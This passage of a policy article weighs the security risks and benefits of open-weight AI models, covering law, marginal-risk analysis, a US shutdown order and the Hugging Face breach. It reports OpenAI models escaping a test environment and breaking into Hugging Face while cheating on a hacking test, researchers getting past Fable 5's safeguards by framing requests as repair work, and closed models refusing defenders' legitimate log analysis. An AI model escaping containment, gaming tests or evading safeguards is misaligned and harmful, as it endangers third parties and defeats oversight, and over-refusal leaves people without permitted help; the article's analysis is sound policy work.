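or about eleven and a half days. At 600 chip-hours, the practised team would need about three days. A company that rents out thousands of such servers would have little reason to notice, and inspecting what customers run would reveal the confidential work of everyone else. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train very large models, but a job of this size would fall far below any such limit.

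Chip controls are better suited to slowing development of the next open model than to stopping misuse of an existing one. They also apply by country, but criminals can rent computers almost anywhere.

### How the law treats open weights

The EU's AI Act partly exempts open models. Developers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They don't have to if they release the model under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it, and publish its weights and information about its design and use. They still need a copyright policy and have to publish a summary of the training data.

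The exemption ends for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers have to test them, including against attacks, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure, whether or not the weights are open. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of active parameters times the number of training tokens. For Kimi K2, which learned from about 15.5 trillion tokens, this gives

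6 × 32 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 3 × 10²⁴,

less than a third of the limit, although the model has a trillion parameters in total. The European Commission can still designate such a model for other reasons, including its abilities.

The United States has no federal law on publishing weights. In July 2024 a Commerce Department agency advised the government to monitor open models but not restrict them yet, and the Trump administration's AI plan of July 2025 encouraged their release. By August 2026, according to Axios, the administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Zhang notes that official bodies have recognised a ban on publication as one of the strongest possible safeguards, but that there is no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

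State laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53 makes large developers publish how they manage serious risks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements. Both laws apply whether or not the weights are open, but SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, over thirty times the estimated training compute of Kimi K2. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down. Legislators limited that duty to copies under the developer's control, and the governor vetoed the bill in 2024.

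China's binding rules on generative AI apply mainly to services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't directly cover someone who downloads a model abroad. In its safety framework, the national standards committee TC260 calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and name prohibited uses. In October 2026 the government proposed export controls that would ban the export of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools for finding software flaws. ChinaTechNews reports that the draft was still open for comment. General models such as GLM-5.3 can also do some of this work. The effect on open releases will therefore depend on whether the final rules treat publishing such weights as an export.

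### Duties a developer can't fulfil after release

Several of these rules assume that a developer can still reach its model.

| Duty | What the developer of a published model can still do |
|---|---|
| Recall a model, which the Commission can demand under the AI Act | Stop offering the file |
| Reduce a serious risk discovered later | Publish a safer version and ask people to switch |
| Track and report serious incidents | Pass on what victims, hosts and researchers report |
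| Protect the weights from theft | Nothing useful, since anyone can download them |
| Mark generated text and images as AI-made | Build in a marker that users can remove |
| Enforce a list of prohibited uses | Take action against users it manages to identify |

A developer can complete its share of testing and documentation before release, so those duties suit open models better than duties that apply after release. Recall is the most serious gap, since an order to Z.ai would not affect the copies of GLM-5.3 that people already have.

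Responsibility for altered copies is also unclear. Under the AI Act, someone who substantially changes a model can become its legal provider and take on some of the duties. The Commission's guidelines suggest this happens when the change uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. For a model at the systemic-risk limit, a third is about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Anthropic's 2,200 chip-hours would come to about 3 × 10²¹ operations, roughly a thousandth of that, if each chip did 400 trillion useful operations a second. Under that test, a person who removed such a model's refusals and published the result would not count as its provider.

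## Does openness leave defenders better or worse off?

A developer loses most of its control over a model when it publishes the weights, so it has to judge beforehand whether the release will help attackers more than defenders. The answer probably varies by defender. A company with security staff, suitable hardware and authority over its own systems can gain a lot from an open model, while a hospital that needs months to install an update may simply face more attacks. Nobody has measured the overall balance, and people often disagree because they compare a release with different alternatives.

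### Working out marginal risk

In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues set out a six-step method for estimating marginal risk. They based it on threat modelling, which security teams use to work out who might attack a system and how. The table applies their steps to a criminal group that rents a server, runs a capable open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, and uses it to break into companies and encrypt their files for ransom.

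| Step | Question | The ransomware group |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who would do what, and with what resources? | A few moderately skilled people with some money attack small companies |
| Existing risk | How much of this happens without the open model? | A lot; groups already buy stolen passwords and ready-made malware, and some misuse closed models |
| Existing defences | What stops it now? | Updates, backups, login checks and staff who read alerts, all often weak in small organisations |
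| What the release adds | How much more harm follows? | Cheap help at most stages of a break-in, with no host to log it or ban the group |
| Who can respond | Could defenders adapt, and how easily? | Software makers, security companies and the targets can; the developer can't recall the model |
| Uncertainty | Which assumptions matter most? | How fast targets patch, how well closed services would have stopped the group, and when a similar model would have appeared |

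The existing risk includes some automated attacks. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* that Sysdig documented in July what it called the first completely autonomous ransomware attack. A later version targeted companies' own trained AI models, which are expensive to replace and may have no backup. Forlini doesn't identify the model used in the attacks, so they don't show what open weights added to the risk.

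The fourth step is the hardest because the answer depends on what the release is compared with. Suppose the group would break into two companies a month without AI, five with stolen accounts on closed services, six with an older open model, and eight with the new one. The release then adds six break-ins a month compared with no AI, three compared with stolen accounts on closed services, and two compared with the older open model. All three figures are correct, so someone can make the release look safer or more dangerous by choosing which one to report.

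Defenders' responses matter just as much. If the group makes *N* attempts and a share *s* of them succeed, it breaks into *Ns* companies. If a model triples *N*, companies are no worse off overall only if better defences cut *s* to a third of its previous value. Some companies might lower their risk that much by using the same model to find their own weaknesses before the group does. Those that change nothing would suffer three times as many break-ins.

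Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to automated searches for software flaws and judged the marginal risk of open models to be low. They knew of no malicious user who had succeeded with one, and they assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools. Open models have since built working exploits, so that finding is now largely outdated. Even in 2024, the researchers found considerable marginal risk for fake sexual images of real people, so the method doesn't automatically favour openness.

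They also acknowledge that the method isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model. It doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits, account for the downsides of withholding the model, or cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

### The case for restriction

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* warns that releasing a model with dangerous abilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", because nobody can recall published weights. AISI also sees value in open models trailing closed ones by months, because defenders with access to the best closed systems can use that time to prepare.

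OpenAI tried to use the gap this way in 2026 by giving its most capable hacking tools only to defenders it trusted. On 7 August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still preparing. Ten days later its president, Greg Brockman, warned in *The Defender’s Window* that an open model due at the end of the month seemed likely to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He linked to GLM-5.3 without naming it, as The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills* points out.

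On 27 August OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies published a joint warning, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The text is in OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The companies were especially worried about hospitals, water utilities and local governments, which often lack the money or staff for security. Some of these organisations can't patch a system without interrupting an essential service, so the companies recommend protecting such systems in other ways.

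These warnings support the argument about preparation time, but neither Brockman nor the letter calls for restrictions on open models. The letter says that worldwide progress in hacking ability "can be a net positive", because no single company should control the future. OpenAI had signed a statement in favour of open weights a month earlier.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further, but he doesn't want a ban either. In a July statement for Anthropic, he called open models without dangerous abilities a public good. He wrote that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition without stopping criminals. He wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and says the tests would have to include China to be effective.

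Amodei also doubts that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. The argument is weaker for software, since a company can send a patch to millions of machines in a day, but it still applies to machines that nobody updates.

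The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) is concerned about malicious groups outside governments. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, examines the spread of open models among these groups and finds that policy hasn't kept up. They probably gain more from a model's release than the best state hackers, who could already break into most targets.

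### The export-control order of June 2026

The US government tested its power to withdraw a hosted model three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the public, while Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received an order to cut off access to two of its models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an American official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Anthropic couldn't check customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

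The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the researchers essentially asked the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

Anthropic tested the claim and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws, and that every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic nevertheless worked with the government on a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. On 26 June the government let a group of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and customers got the model back the next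 day.

The episode shows that a government can get a hosted model shut down worldwide within hours, which it couldn't do with published weights. But the shutdown may not have prevented any attacks. If Anthropic's tests were right, people could get the same help elsewhere, including from a Chinese model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, though the government's letter gave no specific evidence to the contrary.

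The order also gave supporters of openness an argument, because defenders who relied on Mythos 5 lost it for at least two weeks over a dispute about another product's safeguards. An organisation running an open model on its own server wouldn't have lost access that way. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) describes the rules at the time as ad hoc, and OpenAI had limited GPT-5.6 to approved customers at the government's request.

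### The case for openness

In July American companies argued for openness in a joint letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). By 3 August more than 270 organisations, including NVIDIA, Meta, Google and OpenAI, had signed it. They accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models means a failure in one could affect everyone.

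Supporters of open models also argue that more people can examine an open model and find its faults, as with open-source software. The comparison is only partly right. Researchers do need the weights to look for backdoors, but nobody can read weights the way a programmer reads source code.

NVIDIA followed the letter with an alliance of more than 25 organisations that calls open models "defensive assets, not liabilities". Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that companies' positions often match their businesses. NVIDIA sells chips to almost anyone who runs a model, while Anthropic, which didn't sign the letter, sells access to closed models. Business interests don't explain every signature, since OpenAI and Google signed too and mostly sell closed models.

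Z.ai itself warned about GLM-5.3's hacking ability, as Axios reported, but still published the weights after a two-week delay. A small security company could therefore get the same model as a large one without having to persuade anyone that it deserved access, and so could a criminal group.

Open models can do useful defensive work. Two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that the earlier GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws, as Axios reported in June.

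In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Joshua Saxe (2026) says he thinks defenders have the advantage if they adopt AI quickly, because they far outnumber attackers, own far more graphics chips, and can check their software before releasing it. He also points out that AI has been able to write convincing scam messages for years without completely changing how criminals work. A large software company has the advantages he describes, but a town council owns few chips and can't check a supplier's software before release, so it benefits only if its suppliers do the work.

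### The Hugging Face breach

The best-known example of an open model helping defenders comes from July 2026. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes an attack that began with a malicious dataset, which exploited two flaws in the software that processes users' uploads. This let the attacker run code on one of the company's machines. The attacker then took control of the machine, collected passwords and keys for the company's cloud systems, and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend.

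Hugging Face first noticed the intrusion using a language model that sorts security alerts. Its staff then had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried leading closed models, but the services blocked their requests because the log was full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these closed models as Claude Opus and Fable. Staff switched to GLM-5.2 on the company's own machines and finished the analysis in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model there also kept the stolen passwords and keys in the log within the company's systems.

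Hugging Face published its account on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Forlini that the company had probably caught the attack before the humans behind it got involved. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack, according to SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*. The models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability.

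David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, said the episode showed that safeguards had "impaired defensive security". They clearly did so in this case, but Hugging Face was more cautious. It wrote that the experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and advised other organisations to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

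A closed service could solve part of the problem by approving defenders in advance. Brockman recommends that security teams apply for OpenAI's trusted-access programme, which offers a model for investigating incidents. Those teams would still have to send their logs to a supplier. In this case, that could have meant sending evidence to OpenAI before anyone knew that its models had carried out the attack.

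The breach therefore supports having an open model available for emergencies, but one incident isn't enough to establish that open weights help defenders overall. Hugging Face had skilled engineers and powerful hardware, which most victims lack. The law firm Mishcon de Reya argues that the incident counts against relying only on closed systems, since the attack involved no open weights. The incident does show that keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety, but because the attack came from a developer's own test, it is little evidence of what criminals would do with an open model.

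### Lambert's second thoughts

Nathan Lambert has defended open models through most of this debate. In April, after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, he argued in *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that critics were combining too many separate unknowns into one case against openness. In early October, he suggested that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had become an open model in April. He thought there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends.

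He cited GLM-5.3 as evidence, considering it about as capable as Mythos Preview. More than a month after GLM-5.3's release, he saw little public sign of harm. He also thought that critics had in effect made a falsifiable prediction that such models would cripple important computer systems.

A run of disclosures, which some people called "Black October", then revealed serious flaws in widely used software, including PHP and GitLab. On 30 October Lambert wrote that he largely stood by his argument but was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and turbulent period in which the software industry would have to change how it works. He also gave more credit to critics who had predicted instability rather than disaster.

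Black October is ambiguous evidence. The Next Web reported that researchers had found the PHP flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, so the discovery didn't depend on open weights. It gave defenders a chance to repair the flaws, but attackers can also learn where to look from a disclosure. Lambert notes that an attacker must still complete several steps after finding a flaw, as with Epoch AI's Firefox exploit.

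His original test was also rather hard for critics to pass. A quiet month is evidence against the most extreme predictions, but not against a moderate rise in ransomware that nobody has traced to a model.

### How fast can defenders patch?

Preparation time helps only if defenders finish their repairs before the open model arrives. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw today. If the software's maker takes *f* months to release a fix, an organisation takes another *i* months to install it, and a similarly capable open model appears after *g* months, the organisation is exposed to that model for

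*f* + *i* − *g* months,

or not at all if the result is zero or less. With *f* = 2 and *g* = 5, a company that installs the fix within a month is safe in time. A hospital that takes seven months is exposed for four. Delaying the open model by another two weeks would shorten the hospital's exposure by two weeks and make no difference to the company.

This calculation leaves out attackers who already have other tools and assumes that defenders find the flaw first. Publishing the fix can also help attackers find the flaw, as Epoch AI showed with Firefox.

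The evidence on repairs is discouraging so far. Aspen Digital concludes that new models have found more flaws, and found them faster, since April 2026, but repairs have not sped up to match. Saxe believes that defenders have fixed flaws found with AI much faster than attackers have exploited new ones. Both claims may be true if attackers have also been slow. Lambert sees reports of overworked security teams as a sign that the system is responding, though they could equally mean that it is near its limit.

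In a more hopeful example from Brockman, ChatGPT found 13 weaknesses in his personal website in about 15 minutes and fixed them over the next hour. But he owned the site, it was simple, and nobody would have been harmed if it had gone offline. A water company would have to test each change before applying it to the systems that control its pumps.

### How much do closed services restrain attackers?

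Publishing weights adds less risk if criminals can easily misuse closed models. Anthropic says that testers spent thousands of hours on Fable 5 before its launch without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful tasks. It expects somebody to find one eventually, and keeps customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate such attempts.

Safeguards this strict also block honest users. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to refuse many requests that were probably harmless, and the classifier it added after the June order flags ordinary programming work more often. Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that the same request to find a flaw may come from someone who wants to fix it or someone who wants to exploit it. Hugging Face's staff ran into this problem, and the Amazon researchers used the same ambiguity to get past the safeguards by presenting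 their request as repair work.

Monitoring by a model's host may deter attackers even when the model fails to refuse their requests. Saxe argues that until GLM-5.2 appeared, hackers who used a leading model risked leaving a record of their methods and targets with its host. Now they can run a comparable model on eight graphics chips in a warehouse. He expects criminals to start selling private access to such models, much as they already sell malware and stolen passwords.

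If monitoring discouraged attackers, open models removed a valuable deterrent, which is a reason to restrict them. Saxe answers that capable open models already exist, so restricting closed ones now mainly hurts defenders. This is a reasonable argument for giving defenders wider access to closed models, but it doesn't show that publishing an even more capable open model would be harmless.

The available evidence isn't enough to determine how strongly monitoring deterred attackers. Cases published by Anthropic and OpenAI show that some attackers used closed services despite monitoring, but nobody can count those who stayed away because of it.

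### Would the capability arrive anyway?

Some people think the debate over restricting access is already out of date. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) takes this warning to mean that governments no longer expect to keep powerful hacking tools from people who would misuse them.

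Open models have repeatedly caught up with closed ones within months, which supports his view of the general direction. The date can still matter, because a three-month delay could let thousands of organisations install a fix, but a single developer may not be able to create that delay alone. Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro about two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3. If only Z.ai had held back, defenders might have gained just those two months.

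Governments may be able to affect the date by acting earlier. Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China and to stop large-scale distillation, which means training a model on a rival model's answers. He thinks distillation is one reason Chinese models are only a few months behind. Graphistry's researchers suggested that GLM-5.2 might be a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, but this is unconfirmed, and Z.ai didn't respond to Axios's request for comment.

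If distillation matters as much as Amodei believes, hosted models also help produce their open successors, so keeping their weights secret gives only partial protection. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work at the right points in the supply chain, even though developers lose control of the weights once they publish them.
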